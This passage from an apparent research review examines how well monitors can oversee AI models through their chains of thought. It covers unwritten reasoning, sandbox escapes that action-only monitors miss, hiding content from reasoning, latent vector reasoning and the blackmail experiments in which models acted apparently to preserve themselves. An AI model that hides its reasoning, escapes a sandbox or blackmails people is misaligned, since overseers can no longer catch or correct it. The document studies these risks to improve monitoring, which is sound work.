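In the two-share scheme, the agent needs s to compute b = a XOR s, so s must follow from its weights and the text it has been given. Someone with both could in principle recover s. The shares by themselves therefore hide s perfectly only from a monitor whose record leaves out whatever the agent got s from.

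A complete record contains the system prompt, the raw chain of thought and every tool result. The cached states of the remaining tokens may still depend on text that the software has trimmed from the context, so a complete record includes that text too. A monitor that reads a summary of the reasoning doesn't have a complete record.

Even a monitor with a complete record doesn't have access to the model's computation. It can read both the line about audit logging and the command on delta, but to establish that one led to the other, it would have to work out what billions of weights do with the text. A single-step monitor also lacks the line about audit logging.

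*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a paper on training models to write more informative reasoning, separates failures of this kind by cause. The reasoning may omit the information needed to predict the model's behaviour or contain it in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. Omission is especially serious, according to the paper, because reasoning that adds no information to the prompt can't help a monitor, as in the bound of Anwar and colleagues.

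That is true of an ideal monitor, but a real one has limited computing power. Suppose a prompt contains a hard puzzle with one correct answer, and the model always finds it. The prompt already determines the answer, so the written working adds zero bits of information about it. A monitor that can't solve the puzzle would still learn a lot from the working. Entropy doesn't measure how hard information is to extract, so when a model stops writing out its working, a real monitor can lose much more than a calculation based on entropy would show.

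### How much models now work out without writing

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer without a chain of thought. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report that some are weakening faster than they expected.

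In one of AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the highest level was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which notes that they are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

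Another estimate for Astra is compatible with this but much less precise. It uses the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra did too well on the longer tasks for the existing benchmark to show where it starts to fail. Leaving out the benchmarks on which its performance didn't vary gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this also removes benchmarks Astra had mastered.

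Either way, Astra is well above the earlier trend. According to PulseAugur's *Frontier AI models show rapid growth in internal reasoning capabilities*, a summary of a study called *Think Fast*, the horizon without a chain of thought had doubled every year for six years. It had reached just over 3 minutes with GPT-5.5, and the researchers projected that it would reach 25 minutes by 2030, a level Astra may have already reached.

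Forty minutes of a student's work doesn't correspond to any particular depth of computation in a model. A student tries one approach after another, while a model can pursue many in parallel within the same layers and may recognise a type of problem from training. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders still disagree about Astra's architecture, but if the statement is right, depth alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement. Models also seem to be getting better at using the depth they have.

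In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. They also studied how these factors affect *CoT controllability*, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. A model that can control its chain of thought could more easily keep something out of it.

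Pachocki and colleagues found that unwritten reasoning improves when the base model has lower *perplexity* (it predicts text better). Some changes to the architecture also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can raise controllability. Developers already aim for lower perplexity in pretraining, so they would get more unwritten reasoning without trying to. Pachocki and colleagues call unwritten reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

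When OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, the frontier models among them followed instructions about their chains of thought in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. AISI more recently tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, newer models did this better than older ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words.

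These tests measure what models can leave out, not how often they do so without being asked, and AISI gives no figures for that. Competition problems also aren't much like an agent's work, because they come with everything needed to solve them, whereas the agent in the server example had to pick one relevant line out of 40 steps of material.

AISI also tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, under a monitor that checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网, against less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name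 DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts.

The test shows that a monitor limited to actions is getting less reliable, but it doesn't show how much unwritten reasoning contributed, because the monitor couldn't read the written reasoning either. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated operations.

### What models still work out as they write

Other experiments suggest that models do much of their reasoning at about the point where they write it. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes that take the hidden state of a single token and predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. If a model settles on an answer long before writing it, a probe should be able to find it early. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they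 had trained on those tasks.

One task, Parity, was to say whether a given digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Without a chain of thought, the models did little better than chance. With a chain of thought, they went through the sequence and kept count. When one digit remained, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. Every digit was in the prompt from the start, so the models could have looked one digit ahead, but apparently they didn't.

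The failure on Parity is surprising because these models have far more depth than the task needs. A circuit can find the parity of 100 digits by comparing every digit with the target at once, adding up the results in seven levels and checking whether the total is odd. This takes a depth of nine, while the upper bound for even the smallest Gemma 3 model is 4,490. The architecture could do the calculation, but the models haven't learned to do it without writing out the steps. Opaque serial depth is therefore a very loose upper limit on what models now do without writing, and better training could allow them to do much more with the same architecture.

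On easier tasks, which tested common sense and general knowledge, however, the probe often found a hint of the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues interpret this hint as a rough guess rather than a finished line of reasoning, because it was less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to skip the reasoning.

The guess was still useful. When the probe was confident at the start, the model had to answer at once, without reasoning. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the questions from MMLU (a general knowledge test), and none of the Parity problems. Its average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. On questions where the model can skip its reasoning, a monitor can't assume that the written reasoning produced the answer.

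The probes for later text had the right token among their top five predictions more than half the time for only the next two tokens, though predictions further ahead were more accurate on tasks with a rigid structure. A probe can also miss a plan that the model stores in a form the probe can't decode. Both models are much less capable than Astra.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, went further by changing hidden states as well as reading them. They gave nine models small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The expected reasoning restates the equations, writes B = 5, substitutes it, and ends with A = 6. They trained a linear probe for each token position and layer to predict a variable's value, using 10,000 problems, then tested it on 2,000 others.

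Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written reasoning, the best probe for A was right about 18% of the time. The figure was nearly the same for most of the nine models, and it may be no better than guessing the most common digit. Probes could read the intermediate value B, which takes only one addition to compute, about 50% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and between 29% and 67% of the time across the nine models. During the written reasoning, the probes for both variables were right more than 90% of the time in every model. When a problem contained an equation that the model didn't need, no probe for that equation's variable in Qwen2.5-7B was right more than 44% of the time.

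They applied *activation patching* to find out which of these states the model used. They ran the model on a second problem with a different answer, saved its hidden states, and inserted some of them into the run on the first problem. If the output changed to the second problem's answer, the model must have been using the states they replaced. Patching the written reasoning often had this effect, but patching the problem statement hardly ever did. Qwen2.5-7B therefore made almost no use of B before the reasoning began, even though B was sometimes readable there. Several models from other families used it slightly.

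The successful patches were also close to the output they changed. They worked within the equation the model was writing, at the latest equation that stated the numbers it needed, or at the latest place where it had written a needed result. When Qwen2.5-7B computed A = 1 + 5, it took the 5 from the line B = 5 that it had just written, rather than working it out again from the original question. A monitor with a window of a few equations would have covered almost everything the model was using.

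However, the experiment made this outcome likely. Three worked examples in each prompt showed the model how to restate every equation and result. During patching, Kudo and colleagues also kept the surrounding text fixed and let the model generate only the token under study, so a recent copy of each needed value was always available. The results show that a model tends to use a nearby written copy when it has one. In the server example, no copy of the line about audit logging appears between step 3 and step 40, so the agent has to get it from the cache.

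## How much do written reasoning steps depend on distant ones?

In ordinary written reasoning, a step usually depends most on the steps just before it, but weak links to much earlier steps are common. Researchers find these links by interfering with one step and recording how much the model's later predictions change. They usually express the change as a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If P(x) is the probability of outcome x before the change and Q(x) is its probability afterwards, then

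D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The result is in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. Going from a 50–50 choice to 57–43 gives about 0.01 nats. If the model was certain of a word and now gives it a one-in-five chance, the result is about 1.6 nats.

### Three ways to measure a sentence's influence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of single sentences in three ways. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

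**Resampling.** To test sentence Sᵢ, they kept the text before it and let the model write everything from that point again, 100 times. Each new run has some other sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ. They also ran 100 continuations with Sᵢ kept, and compared the final answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

Here A is the answer with Sᵢ kept and A′ is the answer without it. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ keeps only the runs in which the new sentence means something different, because the model often writes the same thing again. A similar formula gives the influence of Sᵢ on a later sentence F:

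importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F occurs | Sᵢ kept) − P(F occurs | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ)

F "occurs" if the run contains a sentence close enough to it in meaning. Resampling measures the *total effect* of Sᵢ, including any effect that passes through the sentences in between. This effect can be negative. In a problem about the digits printed in a book's page numbers, sentence 39 adds up all the 4s. Including it lowers the chance of sentence 83, which rechecks some of those 4s, by 0.22.

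**Receiver heads.** Each layer of this model runs 40 attention computations, or *heads*, side by side. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between tokens to get a(j, i), the attention that sentence j pays to sentence i. They then computed

r(i) = average of a(j, i) over all j ≥ i + 4,

which leaves out the nearest sentences. Most heads spread this long-range attention fairly evenly. A minority, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrate it on a few sentences, and tend to pick the same ones.

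Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether what it reads has any effect, so r(i) measures neither a direct nor a total effect. Some evidence suggests that receiver heads matter. Switching off the 512 of 1,920 heads with the most concentrated attention cut accuracy on a set of problems from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%.

**Blocking.** Bogdan and colleagues kept the whole text fixed and stopped every later token from attending to sentence i, at every layer and head. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block:

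score(i → j) = average over tokens t in sentence j of ln KLₜ,

where KLₜ is the divergence at token t. This isolates the *direct effect*, since sentence i can't act by changing the text in between. "Direct" still includes relays through hidden states, such as a comma in step 20 that carries a fact from step 3, because the block stops the comma from reading step 3 too. But if a sentence in between repeats the content of sentence i, the model can read the copy, and the score may be low even though the model needs the content.

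### Planning and backtracking have the most influence

An older way to find the important sentences is to interrupt the model after each one and make it answer at once. By that test, calculations matter most. With resampling, however, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, including those where the model backtracks, influence the answer more than calculations or recalled facts do. This makes sense if the calculations mostly follow from a plan the model has already adopted. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Receiver heads also attend most to sentences that involve planning, doubt or checking.

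One trace, examined in detail, works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first bit is a zero. Sentence 12 raises the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count. Sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal, and the model's chance of getting the right answer rises sharply there. The blocking scores link sentence 12 to sentence 43, where the model gets 19 instead, and to sentence 66, 54 sentences later, which states that leading zeros don't count. A single trace chosen as an illustration can't show how common such links are.

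The blocking and resampling scores agree only weakly. Their correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces and averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Only about 5% of the pairs in a 144-sentence trace are that close, so the 0.20 mostly reflects distant pairs. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the two methods capture different effects and resampling is noisy, but a correlation of 0.20 is too weak to predict one score from the other for a particular pair of sentences. Some of the agreement may also come from distance alone, if both scores fall as sentences get further apart.

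### Influence that single-sentence tests miss

A model may replace a deleted sentence with something different and then make the original point three sentences later. The deleted sentence then looks unimportant, although its content may have been essential. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until the content stayed away:

importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

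They applied this to four models in a scenario where the models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Under the original measure, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. When the content was removed permanently, sentences that plan the blackmail stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision (0.001 to 0.003 nats), and the models stopped making them after one to four rounds of resampling.

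Influence can also be spread over so many sentences that none of them stands out. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They collected 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt that didn't contain the hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly influenced many small decisions along the way. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A test for strong links between pairs of steps could easily miss this influence, even though it changes the answer.

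### How dependence falls with distance

The most direct figures on distance come from Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Dalton blocked attention in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct while it added four-digit and six-digit numbers, and compared three successive versions of the model:

- SFT, after *supervised fine-tuning* on example answers
- DPO, after *direct preference optimization* on pairs of better and worse answers
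- RLVR, after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards correct answers

The SFT and RLVR versions wrote 202 traces, and all three versions then read the same traces with one unit blocked at a time. A unit is a heading, a bullet point, a sentence or a short phrase. Dalton averages the divergences without taking logarithms:

D(i → j) = (1/|Tⱼ|) Σ_{t ∈ Tⱼ} D_KL(pₜ ‖ p̃ₜ),

where Tⱼ is the set of tokens in unit j, and pₜ and p̃ₜ are the model's predictions without and with the block.

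| Version | Mean for adjacent units (nats) | Mean for units 11 or more apart (nats) | Share of pairs 11 or more apart with at least 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.751 | 0.011 | 17.3% |
| DPO | 1.315 | 0.019 | 24.7% |
| RLVR | 1.424 | 0.022 | 26.1% |

In every version, more than 91% of adjacent pairs exceed 0.01 nats. The average distant link is 65 to 70 times weaker than the average adjacent one, but a sizeable minority of distant pairs still exceed 0.01 nats.

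A trace has many more distant pairs than adjacent ones, so the minority of distant pairs that exceed the threshold can outnumber the adjacent pairs that do. Dalton's traces average about 28 units, and a trace of that length has 27 adjacent pairs and 153 pairs at least 11 units apart. At the RLVR rates, about 25 of the adjacent pairs and 40 of the distant ones would exceed the threshold. But the combined influence of the distant pairs would be less than a tenth as large, since the scores of all 153 would add up to only 3.4 nats, against 38 for the adjacent pairs.

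Addition probably makes dependence look more local than it is in other tasks. A carry goes from one column to the next, and Dalton chose the task partly because its intermediate results are local. The differences between the versions are also hard to attribute to a training method, because the training data changed too.

Averaging over tokens can hide an important link. In the server example, suppose the remembered line about audit logging raises the probability of "delta" from one in five to near certainty and affects nothing else in the command. That is 1.6 nats on one token. The average is about 0.05 nats per token over a 30-token command and 0.008 over a 200-token script. The second figure is below Dalton's threshold, even though the link determined where the script ran.

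Repeated information can also hide a dependence between steps. In a further experiment, Dalton let the model write its own continuation with the block in place. Blocking the unit that uses a carry did little more damage than blocking a random unit, perhaps because the unit before it usually states the carry too. Blocking both did much more damage. The RLVR version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when Dalton blocked a random pair. Testing one step at a time can therefore make each of two steps look dispensable when the model needs at least one of them.

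Blocking the random pairs made the RLVR version do 14 percentage points worse and the SFT version less than four points worse. Some of the blocked units may have contained useful content, but a model may also do worse simply because it was never trained with gaps in its context. Some of the weak distant scores could therefore be side effects of the gaps rather than signs of real dependence.

### Do models need their distant steps?

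*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tested what happens when a model loses most of its earlier reasoning. In its method, Delethink, a model reasons in chunks and carries only a limited amount of text from one chunk to the next. With a context of 16,000 tokens and no training for the method, Qwen3 models did at least as well as they did with their full reasoning, and GPT-OSS models did almost as well. Performance fell on large crossword puzzles, where the model has to keep track of a whole grid.

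This suggests that models can often do without very old reasoning if recent text contains what they need. It doesn't show that they can do without the distant links described in *Thought Anchors*, because a 16,000-token context is almost four times as long as the average trace in that paper. A link spanning 54 sentences would usually fit inside one chunk.

Other evidence suggests that it is useful for steps to depend on distant earlier ones. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and incorrect traces for the same prompts, using saliency maps that estimate how much each step depends on earlier ones. In the model's early layers, correct traces kept a visible link to the question and several earlier steps, while incorrect ones depended mostly on the current step and its neighbours. In later layers, the final summary in incorrect traces had very little connection to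 the early reasoning. The maps alone can't show whether losing these links caused the errors.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that models rely more on the original question again late in their reasoning. Each step's reliance on the question, relative to all earlier text, started high, fell as the model built up its own reasoning, then rose again to a peak between 50% and 80% of the way through. They interpret this as the model checking its answer against the question, but haven't yet tested that explanation.

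### Do the scores only measure distance?

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection to the blocking scores. Lee and colleagues labelled the logical links in 1,260 reasoning traces, such as the link from a premise to its conclusion or from a claim to a later check of it. They then tested whether blocking scores could predict these links in traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest few steps. They conclude that most of the apparent agreement between the scores and the links comes from the distance between steps.

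They also checked 30 pairs with extremely high blocking scores and no labelled link. In 23% of these, the labelling was wrong. The rest had no logical connection or only an indirect one.

Bogdan and colleagues could reply that the scores were never meant to reconstruct an argument. A model can be influenced by a sentence it has no logical reason to use, as with the professor's hint, and it can cite a premise that made no difference to its conclusion. This reply seems right to me, but it needs independent evidence that the scores measure real influence.

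Wei and colleagues provide some of that evidence. For each step in a trace, they ranked the earlier steps by influence, deleted the highest-ranked ones (up to 20% of them), and measured how much less likely the model became to write the step. A better ranking produces a larger drop. They summarised the drops as a score, which for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems came to:

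| Source of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues | 231 |
| Blocking, without logarithms | 196 |
| Blocking, with logarithms | 183 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked to rank the steps after seeing an example | 136 |

AttriCoT has an advantage in this test because it ranks steps by deleting them one at a time, and the test also deletes steps. But blocking beat a much larger model that judged influence by reading the text. This supports the reply that logical links and actual influence differ. The result doesn't fully answer Lee and colleagues, because Wei and colleagues didn't include a ranking that puts the nearest steps first.

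The logarithm may also have put the blocking scores at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues used the version with logarithms that *Thought Anchors* describes. Wei and colleagues found that the version without logarithms did better for all four models they tested on these problems, and for Qwen3-8B the score rose from 99 to 161.

The labels are somewhat biased towards nearby steps. A language model did most of the labelling, and its instructions included a note that the source of a link is usually close to its destination. They also required a minimal set of sources, so a step that affects a later one through an intermediate conclusion has no direct link to it, and a high blocking score for that step counts as a mistake. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious links, was only 0.646 against links that people labelled from scratch.

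A fairer test would compare pairs of steps at the same distance, checking, for example, whether pairs exactly 20 steps apart have higher blocking scores when they are logically linked. Until someone runs that test, the scores are decent evidence that influence falls with distance, but weak evidence about which distant steps matter.

### A worked example

A *dependence matrix* lists the influence of every step on every later one. The matrix below uses invented numbers for a shortened version of the server example, in which the agent reads the configuration file at step 1, does routine maintenance at steps 2 to 4, and runs the script on delta at step 5. Each entry is D(i → j) in nats.

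| Blocked step | Effect on step 2 | Effect on step 3 | Effect on step 4 | Effect on step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Step 2 | – | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Step 3 | – | – | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Step 4 | – | – | – | 0.20 |

The share of influence that comes from non-adjacent steps is

(sum of D(i → j) over pairs with j − i ≥ 2) / (sum of D(i → j) over all pairs with j > i).

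The adjacent entries add up to 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.70. The non-adjacent entries add up to 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.48, which is 0.48 / 2.18, or 22%, of the total.

For step 5 alone, the non-adjacent entries total 0.35 out of 0.55, or 64%, mostly from the configuration file. A trace with a low overall share can therefore still contain a step that depends mainly on something distant, and that step may be the one that matters most for monitoring.

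The share is only a rough summary, because influences don't simply add up. If step 4 repeated the line about delta's audit log, blocking step 1 alone might have no effect on step 5, because the agent could read the copy. If the 0.30 fell to zero and nothing else changed, the non-adjacent share would drop to 0.18 / 1.88, or about 10%, even though the agent would still be relying on the same fact.

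### Dependence isn't danger

Every distant link that Dalton measured came from an addition problem, and none was dangerous. Good reasoning often requires a model to return to an earlier assumption or check an old result, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every strong distant link would mostly flag careful work. Harm can also arise without any distant dependence, as when the support agent fetches too many customer records.

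A sentence can be a useful warning even if it has little influence. In the blackmail scenario, the statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on what the models did, but a monitor should still flag them.

Most importantly for monitoring, the distant step is usually visible text. The 54-sentence link in *Thought Anchors* connects two ordinary English sentences, so a prefix monitor would have both by the time the model wrote the second. Even the professor's hint, which the model never mentioned in its reasoning, was in the prompt.

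GPT-OSS-120B's low score suggests that language models are not very good at telling from the text which step influenced which. But a monitor doesn't always need to trace that influence. If it reads that delta keeps no audit log and then sees an unexplained script about to run on delta, it has good reason to hold the script for review, regardless of why the agent chose that server.

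## What changes when the steps are vectors instead of text?

In *latent reasoning*, a model carries out some or all of its intermediate steps as vectors, without turning them into words. A monitor that reads text can't inspect those steps, and if every step is a vector, it has nothing to read between the question and the answer. It hardly matters whether it is a single-step or a prefix monitor, because the missing steps aren't in the record.

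Written steps rely mostly on their neighbours, but one study suggests that vector steps skip ahead much more. The evidence for skipping is weaker than it looks, but the loss of readable text is a problem whether or not vector steps skip.

### Coconut and CODI

An ordinary model converts its top layer's hidden state into one token, then feeds that token back in at the bottom layer. Coconut, a method from 2024, leaves out the token. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, describes the process, which goes like this:

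1. The model reads the question, and its top layer produces a hidden state h₁ at the last position.
2. The software feeds h₁ in at the bottom layer as the next input, where a token's embedding would normally go.
3. The model runs this input through all its layers, attending to everything earlier, and produces h₂. The software feeds that back in too.
4. After a fixed number of these vectors, the model returns to writing tokens and gives its answer.

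Vectors are attractive because a vector isn't limited to one word and could in principle represent several possible next steps at once. Using vectors also gets around the layer limit, since each one starts again at layer 1. With 60 layers and six vectors, the longest chain of dependent results before the next readable token grows from 60 layers to about 420.

Coconut's training starts with written reasoning and replaces it with vectors in stages. CODI, a method from 2025, instead uses a teacher that reasons in words to train a student that reasons in vectors. Training rewards the student for correct answers and for matching the teacher's hidden states at chosen positions. This doesn't make the student's steps readable, because the teacher's hidden states are also vectors and just as hard for a person to interpret.

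Reinforcement learning reliably improves models that reason in words, but Kshirsagar cites two groups that found no significant gains for models that reason in vectors. One group blamed the training method, which works by raising the probability of useful intermediate tokens, because models that reason in vectors don't produce intermediate tokens.

### Measuring the influence of a vector step

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI versions of three small base models: GPT-2, a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B. Each version reasons in six vectors. The researchers replaced one vector with zeros, let the model recompute everything after it, and looked at what changed.

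On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, zeroing one vector changed the final answer in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it mostly changed the answer in less than 10% of cases. Some steps mattered much more than others, and the most important were often in the middle. Coconut models were generally more sensitive to zeroing than CODI models, and stronger base models were less sensitive.

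They also made the models answer early, after only some of the vectors. On CommonsenseQA, the first few steps were enough for the models to answer most of the questions they would ever get right. On GSM8K, several models kept improving up to the sixth step.

To map influence between steps, Li and colleagues combined the two tests. They zeroed step t, made the model answer after a later step s, and measured how its predictions changed along the tokens of the correct answer:

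W(t, s) = average of D_KL(pₛ ‖ p̃ₛ) over answer tokens and questions,

where pₛ is the prediction after step s in a normal run and p̃ₛ is the prediction after step s when step t is zero. They divided each entry by the sum of all entries to get shares W̄(t, s) that add up to 1, and summarised the shares with two main numbers:

Locality = Σ W̄(t, t + 1)

Span = Σ (s − t) · W̄(t, s), over all pairs with t < s

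Locality is the share of total influence that passes between adjacent steps, and span is the average number of steps that influence travels. Six steps form 15 pairs, five of them adjacent, so if every pair had equal influence, locality would be 0.33 and span would be 2.33. The invented matrix for the server example has a locality of 0.78 and a span of 1.51.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same base models to reason in writing and cut each written chain into at most six steps. On GSM8K, the written chains had short spans, and their locality was at least 0.6 for all three base models. The vector chains had markedly lower locality, longer spans and more influence on the last two steps. In Coconut models, the strongest link from an early step often went directly to step six. CODI models showed this pattern less and varied more. Li and colleagues conclude that influence between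 vector steps often bypasses intermediate steps.

### Does the influence really skip steps?

The diagrams that show these skips leave out links weaker than a tenth of the strongest one, then keep only the strongest outgoing link from each step. A step with a link of 0.30 to step six and 0.29 to its neighbour would appear to affect only step six. This pruning doesn't affect locality and span, because Li and colleagues calculated them from the full matrix.

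A more serious problem is that W measures total effects. After step 1 is zeroed, the model recomputes steps 2 to 5, so a change at step 6 may have passed through all of them. Suppose each of six vectors only copies a number from the vector before it, and the model can turn the number into an answer only after step 6. Zeroing any of the first five vectors destroys the number, but the damage appears only at step 6. The five links into step 6 are then equally strong and all other links are zero, which gives a locality of 0.2 and a span of 3. By these measures, the chain is less local than a matrix whose links are all equally strong.

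Real models are less extreme, but several kept improving on GSM8K up to the last step, so some of the measured skipping may come from late readouts. A Coconut model can skip steps because each position can attend to all the earlier vectors, but W can't be used to tell this skipping from a chain.

To compare Coconut with written reasoning, Li and colleagues represent each written step by a single vector, the final-layer hidden state at its last token. In an ordinary transformer, that state is used only to determine the next token. Later tokens attend to keys and values computed from the inputs to each layer, and the final layer's output isn't one of those inputs. Zeroing it therefore leaves the whole written step readable in the cache, whereas zeroing a Coconut vector removes the entire step. The appendix describes overwriting a step and recomputing what follows in both cases, but doesn't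 explain how the overwritten state of a written step reaches later tokens. The two interventions seem different, and it is hard to tell which way the difference biases the result.

Many written chains may also be too short to contain long links. The sample chain from the GSM8K training data has three equations, which form three pairs. Two of those pairs are adjacent, so locality would be 0.67 even if every pair had equal influence. Li and colleagues say the analysis excludes missing steps but don't explain how they handled those steps in the averages.

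Zeros are also an odd replacement. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to play chess with vector steps, then replaced all the vectors at once. Random noise of the same size, or one fixed vector, made no detectable difference to how often the model's moves were legal. Removing the vectors did slight damage. But zeros reduced the share of legal moves from 61% to 9%, and from 48% to 1% in a version without reinforcement learning. The model apparently didn't use what its vectors contained, but it would have seemed to depend on them heavily if zeros had been the only replacement tested.

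Li and colleagues compared zeros with five other replacements, including average vectors and noise. The same steps tended to matter most, although noisier replacements had smaller effects. Their examples are for one CODI model and show changes in the final answer, not links between steps.

These results are good evidence that changing an early vector can change the answer several steps later, at least in small models with six vectors, but they don't establish that vector reasoning is less sequential than written reasoning. A fairer test would stop later positions from attending to one vector while keeping the vectors in between fixed, as the blocking experiments did with sentences.

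Li and colleagues also tested whether vectors keep more than one answer open. They took yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently in different runs, and measured the probability of the less likely answer at each step. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, the model seemed to have settled on one early. But a separate probe of the hidden states found considerable support for both answers until the last step. A monitor that asks a model for an early answer could therefore wrongly indicate that the model has settled on one.

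### Vector steps in a strict chain

Some latent reasoning is sequential by design. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts*, built a model called MarCos that computes each thought from the previous one:

Nₖ = f(Nₖ₋₁, X, Rₖ),

where Nₖ is the k-th thought, X is the question and Rₖ is a random draw. Given the question, the thoughts form a Markov chain. On school mathematics, MarCos was up to 15.7 times faster than written reasoning without losing accuracy.

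Anything that passes from step 2 to step 30 therefore goes through every thought in between, which would help a monitor if it could read the thoughts. MarCos has a "speaking" layer that translates thoughts into sentences, but this layer uses only one of the two groups of numbers in each thought. Both groups feed into the next thought, so the other group could carry forward information that never appears in a sentence. The model can also omit the sentences for every step except the last.

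Anyone with the weights and the full text can rebuild an ordinary transformer's hidden states, and Coconut's vectors too. MarCos samples randomly during its hidden reasoning, so rebuilding its states would also require a log of the random draws. A model like this could in principle draw a random bit at step 2 and use it at step 7 without the bit ever appearing in the text.

### Written steps with a compressed memory

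Other designs keep written reasoning but change what the model can look back at. In *HybridThinker* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each step in ordinary text and then processes nine special *memory tokens*, whose keys and values act as a summary of the step. The software keeps the summary permanently but deletes the step's own cache entries once the model has finished the next three steps.

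When the model writes step 40, it can attend to the question, all the earlier summaries and the text of steps 37 to 39. It can no longer attend to the text of step 3, though a monitor with the full log can still read it.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the peak number of tokens in the cache by 61.7% and kept average accuracy on four benchmarks at 68.78%, the same as with a full cache. With Llama3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 68.99% to 66.98%. The recent text was important for accuracy. LightThinker, an earlier method that deletes each step's entries as soon as it has summarised them, averaged only 62.94% with the Qwen model.

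Liu and colleagues also found that a model didn't learn to use its summaries properly when it always had recent text available during training. They fixed this by hiding the text of most steps while training it. The problem fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that models tend to take a value from a nearby written copy when there is one.

A summary can also conflict with the text. In one example, LightThinker correctly calculated that a carnival ride cost $4, but later used $8 in its written solution and answered $42 instead of $6. A monitor that had both steps could spot the contradiction, but the log wouldn't show what the summary contained.

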